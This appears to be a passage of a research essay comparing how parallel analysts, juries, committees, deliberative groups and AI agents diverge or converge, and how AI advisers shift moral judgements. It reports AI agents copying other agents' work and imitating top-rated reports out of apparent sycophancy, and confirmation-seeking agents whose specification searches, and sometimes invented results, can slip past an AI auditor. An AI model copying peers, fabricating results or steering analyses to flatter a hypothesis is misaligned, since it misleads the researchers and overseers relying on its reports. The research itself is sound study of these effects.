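Menkveld and colleagues studied convergence directly. Their 164 finance teams worked in secret, submitted their first results, and could then revise them three times. The table shows the fall in spread at each step as a percentage of the first-stage range, calculated from the published regression estimates. The interdecile range covers the middle 80% of estimates.

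| Stage | What changed | Fall in interquartile range | Fall in interdecile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Teams received written comments from two anonymous evaluators | 13% | 41% |
| 3 | Teams received the five highest-rated papers, without names | 24% | 21% |
| 4 | Teams no longer had to supply code for their results | 10% | 6% |
| All | | 47% | 68% |

The overall falls are statistically significant, but most of the individual steps are not, so it is uncertain which steps mattered most. The median estimate hardly moved. This would happen if teams corrected unrelated mistakes that had made some estimates too high and others too low, or if they all drifted towards the middle.

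In the 2021 working paper, the teams with the most extreme results mostly kept them. Menkveld and colleagues report that the standard deviation fell by only 8.5% in the raw data, compared with 53.5% after they limited the influence of outliers. The 53.5% figure adds up approximations that are accurate only for small changes, and an exact conversion gives about 41%. The teams with the most extreme results therefore did little herding or learning, although some of them probably had the most to correct.

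The other clue is the spread of the teams' t-values, which are estimates divided by their standard errors and measure how strong the evidence is. The standard deviation of the t-values rose by about 14% after the written comments and fell by an insignificant 4% after teams saw the top papers. It then fell by about 30% in the final stage, when a team could adopt a number without being able to reproduce it. Menkveld and colleagues point out that teams may have given some weight to other people's results, which would produce convergence automatically.

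A team that borrows another team's result isn't necessarily herding. The organisers added the final stage partly for teams that recognised a better method but couldn't program it. Such a team would have a good reason to borrow the result, but another might borrow it because it came from a highly rated paper.

The earlier stages are just as hard to interpret. The written comments come closest to giving teams reasons without conclusions, but each evaluator had read nine or ten papers and could have passed on what other teams had done. The top papers gave teams arguments, results and a mark of approval together. Every team also went through the stages in the same order, and no comparison group revised its work without new information, so some of the improvement may have come from teams rechecking their own work. The design shows that researchers' estimates can converge a great deal, but not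 how much of that convergence comes from correction and how much from imitation.

Teams don't always converge after seeing each other's results. In the immigration study by Breznau and colleagues, no team voluntarily changed its models after the organisers revealed the results. The teams may have been reluctant to change because they had submitted their plans in advance, whereas the organisers of the finance study invited a new submission at every stage. Teams that kept their models weren't herding, but they may have ignored good criticism.

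### A pilot with 150 AI agents

In a pilot for *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave a version of the finance teams' task to 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Of these, 100 ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6, according to their later account of the pilot. Each agent estimated the yearly change from 2015 to 2024 in six features of trading in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The data contained about seven billion rows, yet the pilot cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

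The agents first worked in isolation, then revised their reports after receiving written AI reviews, and again after seeing the five top-rated reports. The isolation was necessary because in trial runs without it, agents found and copied other agents' work.

In the first stage the analysts disagreed, often because of one choice. The table shows the most influential choice for each feature and the share of the variance in estimates that it explained on its own.

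| Yearly change in | Interquartile range (points) | Most influential choice | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Whether to ignore the sign of the measure | 17% |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | 0.43 | Logarithm or original units | 88% |
| Realised spread | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Dollars or number of shares | 95% |
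| Volatility | 0.54 | Logarithm or original units | 21% |
| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |

The 95% figure is striking because coded choices explained so little in the immigration study, but it applies only to trading volume. For three of the six features, the most influential choice explained 21% or less.

Agents that measured volume in dollars found a typical rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right because the price of SPY rose over the decade, so fewer shares could change hands for more money. Among agents that made the same choice, the interquartile range was at most 0.25 points. Nearly all the disagreement was therefore about what "volume" meant, which better analysis could not have resolved.

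#### Review changed the reports but not the spread

Two AI evaluators, one running on each model, rated every report and criticised its methods. In response, 42% of the 150 agents changed a measure, and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a percentage point a year. Yet the interquartile range changed by less than 11% for every feature. Across all six features, 28% of estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away.

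Gao and Xiao conclude that a round of simple AI review does not remove disagreement. That seems right, but it doesn't show that AI review reduces disagreement less than human review does. The human teams' interquartile range fell by only about 13% after written comments, and that fall was not statistically significant either. Human review may have done more to reduce the spread of the outer estimates, where the finance teams' range narrowed most.

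The agents may have learned something even though they did not converge. If one reviewer gives a good reason to count shares and another gives a good reason to count dollars, two agents could each improve their reports by switching to the measure the other started with, which would leave them as far apart as before.

#### Did the agents imitate the top reports?

The third stage had a much larger effect. After agents read the five top-rated reports, the interquartile range fell by 80–99% within what Gao and Xiao call "converging measure families", groups of agents that used the same type of measure and whose estimates came together. This figure excludes families that did not converge, as well as disagreement between families. Across all 150 agents, the range rose for some features and fell for others.

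Gao and Xiao attribute the convergence largely to imitation. Their best evidence comes from the analyses of market efficiency. The top reports used variance ratios, which compare price movements over short and long periods. Of the agents that had used autocorrelation, which measures how well one price change predicts the next, 71% switched to variance ratios. Gao and Xiao consider both measures valid, so the agents who switched were not correcting an obvious mistake.

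Some of this could still have been learning. In the first stage, every Opus agent had used variance ratios, while 87% of Sonnet agents had used autocorrelation, so the agents that switched must have been mostly or entirely Sonnet agents. The top reports may have contained an argument for variance ratios that they had not considered. Nobody can rule this out, because the agents saw the arguments, the results and the selection by rating together.

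The volume estimates are odder, because 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao describe this as a near-random reshuffle and cite it as a sign of imitation. It does count against learning, since agents that were already counting shares should not have switched if there was a convincing argument for counting them.

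But it doesn't fit simple imitation either. If the agents had all copied the same favourite, both camps should have ended up with a similar mix of measures. Instead, 87% of the dollar camp finished with shares, against at most 32% of the share camp. Most agents in each camp dropped the measure they had been using. The top reports may have included both measures, and the agents may have read the instruction to submit "another revised version" as a request to change something. Gao and Xiao could test this by asking some agents to revise again without showing them any reports.

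The swap also did little to produce agreement. Suppose that 90 agents had measured volume in dollars and 60 in shares, roughly as in the first stage. After the switches, about 35% would use dollars and 65% would use shares. More than a quarter of the agents would still use each measure, so the interquartile range for volume would stay close to its original 10.7 points.

Imitation therefore seems a likely explanation for the change in market efficiency but a doubtful one for volume, especially as agents had copied one another in the trial runs. Gao and Xiao suggest that the underlying cause is *sycophancy*, the agents' tendency to go along with what they are shown. They add that their instructions were simple and that better-designed systems might behave differently. They used newer Claude models for later parts of the project, and those models might also respond differently to the same reports.

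#### Agreement without contact

AI agents can also agree without learning from each other or herding. Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, running on gpt-5.2-codex and gpt-5.3-codex. Although the agents worked separately, 34 measured volume in shares, and the interquartile range of their estimates was only 1.7 points.

Such agreement can include shared mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of AI agents in science, cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was equivalent to only about two independent votes because the judges' errors overlapped. If every pair of judges' errors were equally correlated, a correlation of about 0.44 would produce this result, since 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) is about 2. A "top-rated" report may therefore owe its rating to a preference the raters share.

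### Tests that could separate the causes

To separate learning from herding, the fund would have to control what each group sees. After collecting the first ratings, it could assign the twenty-four groups at random to four conditions, with six groups in each:

| | Others' ratings hidden | Others' ratings shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Others' arguments hidden** | A second look with nothing new | Conclusions without reasons |
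| **Others' arguments shown** | Reasons without conclusions | Both |

Groups that reconsider their ratings without seeing anything new show how much ratings drift on their own. Movement beyond that drift is herding in groups that see only others' ratings, and probably learning in groups that see only others' arguments. Neither the study of finance teams nor the study of AI agents had a group that reconsidered without new information, and neither showed anyone others' conclusions alone.

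The hardest part would be hiding the conclusions, because the arguments often reveal them. A group that reads five arguments for a fair span of life and one against will guess what the others decided. The fund could reduce this problem by removing names and counts and presenting equal numbers of arguments on each side. Even then, the test would show only that a group responded to arguments. It wouldn't show that the arguments were good, because an AI adviser might make a poor one sound excellent.

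A *planted answer* tests for this more directly. The fund could circulate an argument for a high rating that depends on a survival figure contradicted by the briefing, and tell only half the groups that many others accepted it. If those groups moved further towards a high rating than the rest, the argument's reported popularity must have caused the difference. Inventing that popularity would deceive the citizens. A more honest version would use a flawed argument that some earlier groups really had accepted, and show the new groups different selections of the earlier groups' responses, labelled as selections. With AI agents, researchers could plant a report with a coding error and decide at random whether to label it "top-rated".

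The fund could also ask each citizen for a private rating a few weeks later. People who returned to their original views had probably changed them just to agree with the others. But this test would miss an information cascade, because the third diner sincerely believed that A was better and would say so in private. To detect a cascade, the fund could ask whether people would keep their rating if most other groups had since changed theirs. Those who had relied on others' conclusions should be more willing to move than those who had relied on the arguments, although people may not predict their own reactions well. The private test is hard to apply to AI agents, because a model in a new session without the earlier reports would probably return to its usual preferences, whatever had caused the change.

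Most of these tests work even if nobody knows the correct moral answer. Showing arguments and ratings separately reveals what made people change their ratings, and private ratings reveal whether the change lasted. The planted answer also works, as long as its flaw is one of fact or logic. The flaw can't be a moral principle that the organisers merely find unconvincing, for the same reason that they can't screen moral framings neutrally.

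Researchers who study data analysis can also simulate data with a known effect and check whether revised estimates move closer to it. The fund has no equivalent test, so it could establish that its groups changed their ratings because of arguments and still not know whether the new ratings were better.

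## Moral questions that separate groups have already deliberated

Researchers have put the same moral question to separate groups in mock trials, ethics reviews and public events. None of the groups described here had an AI adviser, so their results can't be used to measure an adviser's effect. But the health fund can use them to get some idea of how much groups might differ without an adviser, and to identify sources of variation it might overlook, such as the scale on which groups give their answers.

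### Mock juries on punishment and dollars

Juries in some American civil cases can award *punitive damages*, which punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. A jury has to judge how bad the conduct was and then turn that judgement into a sum of money. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1998), in *Assessing Punitive Damages (with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law)*, found that in personal injury cases, people's judgements of how outrageous the conduct was and how severely to punish it were relatively uniform, but their dollar awards were erratic.

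The response scale probably explains much of this difference. A rating scale has a top and a bottom, usually with labels, but dollar awards have no upper limit, and jurors have no guide to what sum counts as severe. If two jurors each rate one case 3 out of 10 and another 7 out of 10, the first might award $50,000 and $500,000, while the second awards $1 million and $10 million. They agree on which case is worse and that it deserves ten times the penalty, but the second juror's awards are twenty times the first's.

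In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) tested more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total, and found that deliberation made dollar awards more erratic. If each jury had adopted its members' median figure, awards would have varied less between juries than between individual jurors. Instead, juries tended to award more than their pre-discussion median. The researchers call this the severity shift and attribute it to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one.

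Comparing the juries' final awards would not reveal this shift, or any other bias that all the juries share. The fund would have the same problem if it were easier to argue for favouring the young than against it, though its citizens' initial ratings would reveal the shift.

When juries used a rating scale for the severity of punishment, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones. Psychologists call this *group polarisation*, and it can turn small initial differences into large ones. Suppose one of the fund's groups happens to start with an average of 55 and another with 45. If each moves five points further from the middle of the scale, the gap doubles from 10 points to 20.

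These juries knew that no defendant would have to pay, and real juries might take more care over the amount. This objection applies less to the finding about scales, because the ratings were just as hypothetical as the dollar awards.

### One application, many ethics committees

England's Health Research Authority has 67 research ethics committees and sometimes sends the same application to many of them to see how consistent they are. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed the minutes from two of these exercises. They also analysed a third case, in which researchers submitted one trial to twelve committees that did not know they were being compared.

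| Application | Committees | Opinions | Chance that two committees differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary tract infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 51% |
| "Safer sleep boxes" for newborns who sleep beside a parent | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 39% |
| A trial of transfusion practices in premature babies | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 41% |

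The last column is calculated from the opinions. A provisional opinion means that the committee wants changes or answers before it decides. The third row gives final opinions, after ten of the twelve committees had asked the researchers for written responses. (These figures come from the paper's results section. Its discussion section says that every provisional opinion became favourable, which doesn't fit.)

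Several earlier studies had found that committees mostly reach similar decisions but give different reasons. In these exercises the decisions differed too. The first two rows may exaggerate the disagreement, because the committees couldn't question the researchers, as they normally would. Two committees might have had the same worries and disagreed only about whether the researchers could resolve them. Trace and Kolstoe found nothing in the minutes that clearly explained why similar discussions had led to different opinions. The committees may have had different thresholds for refusal, just as the brain-imaging teams had different thresholds for activity.

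To compare reasons, Trace and Kolstoe sorted the committees' comments into themes and counted a theme as widely shared if at least half the committees had raised it. On average, widely shared themes made up 23% of a committee's themes for herbal medicine, 35% for sleep boxes and 32% for the trial in premature babies. Most of the themes a typical committee raised were therefore raised by fewer than half the committees.

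This score can penalise thoroughness. One committee raised 13 of the 14 widely shared themes about sleep boxes but scored 0.33 because it also raised 26 others. Another raised seven of the 14 and scored 0.44. In the herbal medicine exercise, most of the less common themes were administrative, such as clarifications to an information sheet, so a group that missed one did not necessarily reason differently about the ethics.

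The trial in premature babies gives clearer evidence of a moral disagreement. Its researchers planned to enrol babies unless someone opted out on their behalf. All twelve committees discussed this plan, the researchers defended it, and nine committees eventually approved the trial. The other three considered opt-out consent ethically invalid, two of them for any randomised trial. Since the three gave the same reason, their refusals look more like a difference in values than like noise.

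Still, each committee is a standing body with its own members and habits, so the exercises can't separate the effect of a committee's membership from the effect of what happened in its meeting. It is also unclear how much agreement the authorities should want. Some ethicists think the authorities should concentrate on making committees apply the written rules in the same way. Trace and Kolstoe reply in *Reviewing code consistency is important* that committees must also judge the scientific justification, the methods and the competence of the research team. If committees are asked to use judgement, the authorities will probably have to accept some variation in their decisions.

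### Two-minute debates in groups of three

*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest set of parallel moral discussions covered here, with 1,096 groups of three at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and 194 at a TED conference in Vancouver. Participants first rated how acceptable an action was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they were. Each group then had up to two minutes to agree on a joint rating, or to write an X if it couldn't. In Buenos Aires, people then gave a second private rating.

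About 73% of the discussions in Buenos Aires seem to have ended in agreement, judging by how many private ratings came from groups that agreed and how many came from groups that didn't. Groups whose members started far apart agreed less often. But a group that started at 0, 5 and 10 was more likely to agree than one that started at 0, 9 and 10, although two members of the second group nearly agreed from the start. Agreement was also more likely when the middle member was confident and the member with the lowest rating was not. Navajas and colleagues call confident people with moderate views "confident grays" and think these people act as mediators.

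This explanation is plausible but not proven, because nobody assigned confidence at random. Confident moderates may also be better talkers or know more about the issue. Part of the advantage of balanced groups could be statistical. Navajas and colleagues asked 98 students to rate the scenarios twice without any discussion, then combined them into imaginary groups of three. Even here, balanced groups converged slightly more, since only two of the three members had to drift towards the middle. But discussion clearly had an effect, since 45.5% of people with extreme ratings changed them after it, compared with only 12.8% without it.

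The study also reports how much the joint ratings varied. The table compares that variation with the standard deviation that random membership would produce if every group averaged its members' first ratings, calculated with the same rule as for the health fund.

| Action | Individuals' first ratings | Predicted for group averages | Actual group ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings have consensual sex once | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
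| Parents smother a crying baby to save the family from soldiers | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| A couple ends a pregnancy at 20 weeks | 3.9 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Researchers delete an AI that asks them not to | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| The same AI case, in Vancouver | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| A company lets parents select embryos for traits such as height | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The groups varied more than averaging would predict in every case, but noisy discussions aren't the only possible explanation. The last column includes only groups that agreed, and like-minded groups agreed most often. Selecting such groups increases the spread because, for example, three people who all start at 0 will give a joint rating of 0.

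Navajas and colleagues also found that the member with the middle rating had the most influence on the joint rating, so the groups weren't simply averaging. Suppose half the population would answer 0 and the other half 10. If random groups of three averaged their members' ratings, the joint ratings would have a standard deviation of 2.9. If they adopted the middle rating instead, every group would give 0 or 10, and the standard deviation would be 5. On a question that divides people sharply, the way groups combine their members' views can greatly affect how much their joint ratings vary, even if nobody changes their mind.

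In three of the four Buenos Aires scenarios, people's private ratings varied more across the crowd the second time than the first. For abortion, the standard deviation rose from 3.9 to 4.2. If people moved towards the other members of their own group, as those who reached agreement apparently did, the groups must have moved further apart from each other. Alternatively, people in the groups that failed to agree may have become more extreme.

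Two minutes is very little time to discuss a moral question, and TED audiences are not representative of the public. The researchers also had little control over what people said, so they can't tell which groups were persuaded by an argument and which chose a middle answer to finish in time.

### What deliberative polls measure

Deliberative Polling, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, is closer to what the health fund has in mind. The organisers recruit a random sample of the public, send everyone a balanced briefing, and randomly assign them to small groups. The groups discuss the issues with a moderator over a few days, and question a panel of experts between discussions. Everyone fills in an anonymous questionnaire before and after.

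Researchers have pooled the results of 21 such polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. The polls covered 139 policy issues, which gives 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. For each combination, the researchers looked for three changes that might suggest social pressure:

- *Homogenisation* is a fall in the standard deviation of opinions within the group.
- *Polarisation* is a move in the group's average towards whichever end of the scale was nearer at the start.
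- *Domination* is a move in the group's average towards the initial average of its more advantaged members, such as men or people with higher incomes.

Each measure is negative if the opposite happens. The table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Change | Average size | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 1.3 points | 59.5% |
| Polarisation | −2.2 points | 45.4% |
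| Domination, by type of advantage | −1.5 to 0.8 points | 44.7% to 48.5% |

People changed their minds by an average of about 20 points. The researchers argue that social pressure would have regularly produced all three changes, and that the near absence of these changes suggests people were mostly weighing the merits. The results are evidence against strong, consistent pressure, but weaker evidence that good reasons changed people's minds, because opinions drifting at random would also polarise about half the time. The researchers were also assessing polls they describe as their own.

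The main problem for a rerun is that none of these tests measures the spread between groups. Suppose two groups start with an average of 60 each. One moves to 70, which counts as 10 points of polarisation, and the other moves to 50, which counts as −10. The average polarisation is zero, but the groups are now 20 points apart. The groups in each poll also heard the same expert panels, which may have kept their views closer together than fully separate deliberation would have.

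*Beyond Polarization* (2026) raises the related concern that standard measures of polarisation may miss complex ways in which opinions reorganise during deliberation. It suggests that people selectively take up well-reasoned arguments. But it also finds that different notions of argument quality relate differently to the outcome, so whether the best arguments won would depend on the definition of "best".

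Mock juries polarised, while these groups, if anything, became more moderate. One likely reason is that a jury has to agree on a verdict, whereas deliberative polls require no joint decision and discourage people from announcing their overall position. The researchers suggest that these rules reduce social pressure, but the 21 polls provide no test of this because they all followed much the same rules. In Buenos Aires, where groups did try to agree, polarisation and its opposite were about equally common (41.1% and 42.5% of discussions), so a joint decision doesn't always push groups to extremes. The fund's groups must each settle on one rating, so in this respect they resemble the juries more than the polls.

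### Worlds that start the same

Groups can also reach different answers because of who happens to answer first. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts measured this effect in 2006 with an online music market of 48 songs by little-known bands. They randomly assigned some of their roughly 14,000 participants to one of eight "worlds", where people could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads. The researchers measured each song's appeal by the choices of other participants, who saw no download counts.

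The most successful songs differed from world to world. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but how well the rest did was hard to predict. Since the worlds had the same songs and randomly assigned visitors, the differences probably arose because later visitors followed early visitors' choices.

Michael Macy and colleagues applied this design to politics in 2019, in two experiments with 4,581 people. Some participants could see how earlier Democrats and Republicans in their world had answered a question, and others could not. The parties disagreed much more in the worlds where people could see earlier answers. But when Republicans took a side in one world, Democrats were nearly as likely as Republicans to take it in another. Someone who saw only one world might have attributed the division to the parties' deepest values, even though the parties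 could easily have taken opposite sides.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. It starts with one "yes" and one "no", and each new person says yes with a probability equal to the share of yes answers so far. If the first person says yes, the second has a two-thirds chance of doing the same. As more people answer, the share of yes answers in each world settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. If 1,000 people instead answered independently, each with a 50% chance of saying yes, the share would end up between 47% and 53% in about 95% of worlds.

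Real people do not just copy the running total, and the music experiment suggests that their own preferences limit how much early choices influence them. In both experiments, people saw others' choices without hearing their reasons. Herding is therefore a likely mechanism, but the results can't show whether a good argument would have overturned an early lead.

In the same way, the first person to speak in each of the fund's twenty-four groups might set that group's direction. The citizens' existing views about age should limit this effect, but the fund can't assume that they remove it.

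### Where the spread came from

The response scale best explains the erratic dollar awards, because judgements of the conduct itself were fairly uniform. It may also explain some of the ethics committees' disagreement, if they drew the line between "provisional" and "unfavourable" in different places. The fund's scale is better than dollars because its ends are labelled, but groups aren't told what 50 means. The fund could also ask each group to decide a few specific cases, such as whether a 30-year-old should be treated before a 60-year-old who has waited twice as long. If two groups gave ratings of 40 and 60 but decided every case the same way, they would probably be using the scale differently. The cases could also reveal disagreement between groups that both gave 50.

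The influence of early movers has the strongest experimental support, but only in settings where people saw others' choices without their arguments. The studies of juries, committees and groups of three did not vary who spoke first, so early speakers might explain much of the spread in their results or hardly any of it.

Differing values clearly mattered to the committees that rejected opt-out consent. They probably mattered in Buenos Aires too, where between 34% and 56% of people gave a rating of 0 or 10, depending on the scenario. If the fund's citizens disagreed as much about age as that audience did about abortion, their individual ratings would have a standard deviation of 39 points instead of the 20 assumed earlier. The average ratings of randomly chosen groups of twelve would then have a standard deviation of 39/√12, or about 11 points, from random membership alone. That is more than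 the whole spread of 10 in the fund's example.

A better test would compare groups whose members started with the same views. The public data from Buenos Aires and Vancouver cover well over a thousand groups, so many must have started with nearly identical sets of ratings. Suppose groups whose members started at 0, 5 and 10 ended up with joint ratings anywhere from 2 to 8. Because their initial ratings were the same, that spread would have to come from the discussion or from differences the ratings don't capture, such as how confident members were and why they held their views.

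## How conclusions move when the AI analyst or adviser is changed

Groups without an AI adviser already differ, so the fund needs to know how much more they would differ if each had a different AI adviser. A new AI may reach a different conclusion itself or lead people to a different one, and either can happen without the other. For example, an AI that would rate priority for the young at 80 might present both sides so evenly that a group settles on 50. Changes in the AI's own conclusions are easier to study, because researchers can run an AI thousands of times on the same question.

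### Five personas and 4,946 analyses

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI agents three datasets, each with a hypothesis and a precisely defined quantity to estimate:

- the red-card data, to test whether dark-skinned players receive more red cards;
- a randomised trial of programmers, to test whether AI assistance makes coding tasks take longer;
- American election surveys, to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology.

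The agents ran on four models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3 Coder 480B. Each agent also received one of five sets of instructions, or *personas*. After each run, a separate AI auditor read the full transcript and rejected the run if it had serious faults, such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity.

| Persona | Instructions | Audit rejection rate |
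|---|---|---|
| Negative | Expect the hypothesis to be false | 21% |
| Standard | No stated expectation | 23% |
| Positive | Expect the hypothesis to be true, but use sound methods | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the most supportive analysis that is still defensible | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, as the overriding goal | 57% |

Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. Agents with the same data, hypothesis and persona still reached different conclusions. Changing the persona from the negative one to the strong confirmation-seeking one raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis by 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the programming trial. Bertran and colleagues don't specify whether these figures cover all the runs or only those that passed, but they report that the persona affected the conclusions in both sets.

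These large gaps come from changing an agent's instructions rather than the model, but the choice of model also mattered. With the same persona, the four models could differ substantially on the red-card data and the programming trial, though their results were similar on the election surveys. Gao and Xiao's pilot, which used slightly newer Claude models, also found that different models tended to make different analytic choices.

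### Why the audit left a gap

The auditor judged each run separately, but the bias came from choosing among defensible runs. Suppose a dataset allows 20 defensible specifications, and 6 of them support the hypothesis. A neutral analyst who picks one at random will report support 30% of the time. An analyst who tries all 20 and reports the most favourable one will always report support, and an auditor who examines that specification will find nothing wrong.

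The auditor in this study could also see the search in the transcript, and it often objected. But if it rejected half of the analysts that searched, the other half would all still report support, and the gap would remain 70 points. Rejections narrow the gap only if the rejected runs were more favourable than those that passed, perhaps because they relied on invalid methods. This seems to have happened to some extent, since the audit reduced the gap without removing it.

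The auditor may itself have been biased. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts, and it rejected 18% of that model's runs, compared with 48% of Qwen3 Coder's. Sonnet may have done better work, but an auditor may also be more lenient towards analyses that resemble those it would produce.

The positive and negative personas produced only a modest difference. Both added an expectation to the standard instructions on rigour, so the agents followed much the same procedure. The modest difference fits the red-card study, in which the human teams' prior beliefs barely correlated with their estimates. The confirmation-seeking personas changed the procedure, with instructions to try many specifications, use one-sided tests and make the most supportive result the main one.

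Bertran and colleagues suggest that ordinary users might have similar effects. A user who calls a hypothesis plausible resembles the positive persona, and a user who asks for supporting evidence resembles the confirmation-seeking persona. If moral advice works the same way, a citizen may change the adviser's answer less by saying she favours the young than by asking for the best case for favouring them. However, the study included no moral questions, and its strongest instructions were deliberately extreme.

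More specific instructions can also reduce the variation. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented method for the red-card data, and let them depart from it for good reason, the estimates clustered around that team's result.

### Advice with and without reasons

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, studied the second effect, on people. In their dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Each participant read short advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then judged whether pushing the stranger was right. The advice came with or without an argument, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". The table shows how many of the 1,269 participants thought pushing was right.

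| Source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Opposite advice led people to very different judgements, but adding an argument to the advice made no significant difference to those judgements. People found ChatGPT's advice more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 versus 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6). Krügel and colleagues think people welcome any advice as a way out of a dilemma and afterwards justify having followed it.

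The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how far each kind of advice moved people. Other studies find that most people oppose pushing, which suggests that the advice to push had the larger effect. Krügel and colleagues also analysed only participants who could later identify the adviser and the advice. That makes sense for their question, but it probably inflates the estimated effect, because inattentive people are less likely to follow advice.

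The advice came from ChatGPT in December 2022, and participants only read it. An adviser that can converse might have more influence. In political experiments with British adults, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that conversation was more persuasive than a written message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. Krügel and colleagues also note that later versions of ChatGPT recognise this dilemma and decline to take a side, but did not test how those answers affect people.

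Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons did matter. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. A control group answered alone. The others first heard answers from four actors posing as participants, from an "AI" that gave only its answer, or from an "AI" that added a sentence or two of philosophical justification. On 12 of the dilemmas, these answers went against what people normally consider right. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice, so the study tested how people reacted to something they believed was an AI and did not test an actual model.

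Venerina and colleagues report that the AI with reasons produced more conformity than the AI without them (d = 0.80). The difference between the AI with reasons and the human majority was small and not statistically significant (d = 0.22), but with only about 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The measure is also a problem. Venerina and colleagues say it records distance from the control group's typical answers, so a low score means high conformity. But the scripted answers were supposed to contradict the control group's, so anyone who followed them should have scored high. If the description of the measure is accurate, the ranking is backwards. The description may be wrong, but until somebody clears this up, the result is weak evidence that reasons make an AI more influential.

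The study's other comparison doesn't depend on that measure. Participants spoke their answer aloud and also wrote it on a private form. The two answers differed 56% of the time in the group with the human majority, 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons, and 0.8% with the AI that gave none. People often went along with other humans only in public, a clear case of herding, but they had little reason to do so with a machine. Consistent answers don't prove that the AI convinced them, because people who ignored it would also give the same answer both times.

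### Advisers with opposed moral outlooks

The experiment closest to the fund's study gave people advisers with different moral theories. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4o to reason either as a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results, or as a utilitarian, who holds that the best act is the one that does the most good overall. In the first of two experiments, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with a randomly assigned adviser and judged them again.

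In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten, the act does too little good to justify the harm, so both theories reject it. If *C* is the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the theories conflict, and *A* is the share when they agree, the standard formulas for the two inclinations are:

Utilitarian inclination: *U* = *A* − *C*

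Deontological inclination: *D* = *C* / (1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects nine of ten acts when the theories agree, but five of ten when they conflict, has *U* = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and *D* = 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. Measuring the two separately shows whether an adviser strengthened one outlook or weakened the other.

After the conversations, people with the deontological adviser had a stronger deontological inclination than those with the utilitarian one (d = 0.90), and people with the utilitarian adviser had a stronger utilitarian inclination (d = 0.98). Both differences were large, and smaller ones remained two weeks later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports changes that lasted two weeks.

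The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that judged the dilemmas without an adviser. Participants given the utilitarian adviser showed stronger utilitarian inclinations than that group (d = 0.67). Those given the deontological adviser showed stronger deontological inclinations (d = 0.77) and weaker utilitarian inclinations (d = −0.75) than the same group.

Participants then rated 11 new policies, such as compulsory organ donation and mandatory vaccination, which the advisers had not been set up to discuss. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological adviser, by strengthening participants' deontological inclinations, lowered their agreement with ten of the policies and their willingness to vote for each of the 11. They found no such effect for the utilitarian adviser. These estimates assume that people's moral inclinations shaped their views on policy, an assumption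 the researchers did not test by experiment. If the finding holds, an adviser could make the fund's citizens warier of changing any rule, whatever they think about age.

### Ordinary models on the same policy questions

A company is unlikely to sell a strictly deontological AI model, so the fund also needs to know how much ordinary models differ. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed one of 12 policy topics, such as taxes, climate or the rules for chatbots, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes on average.

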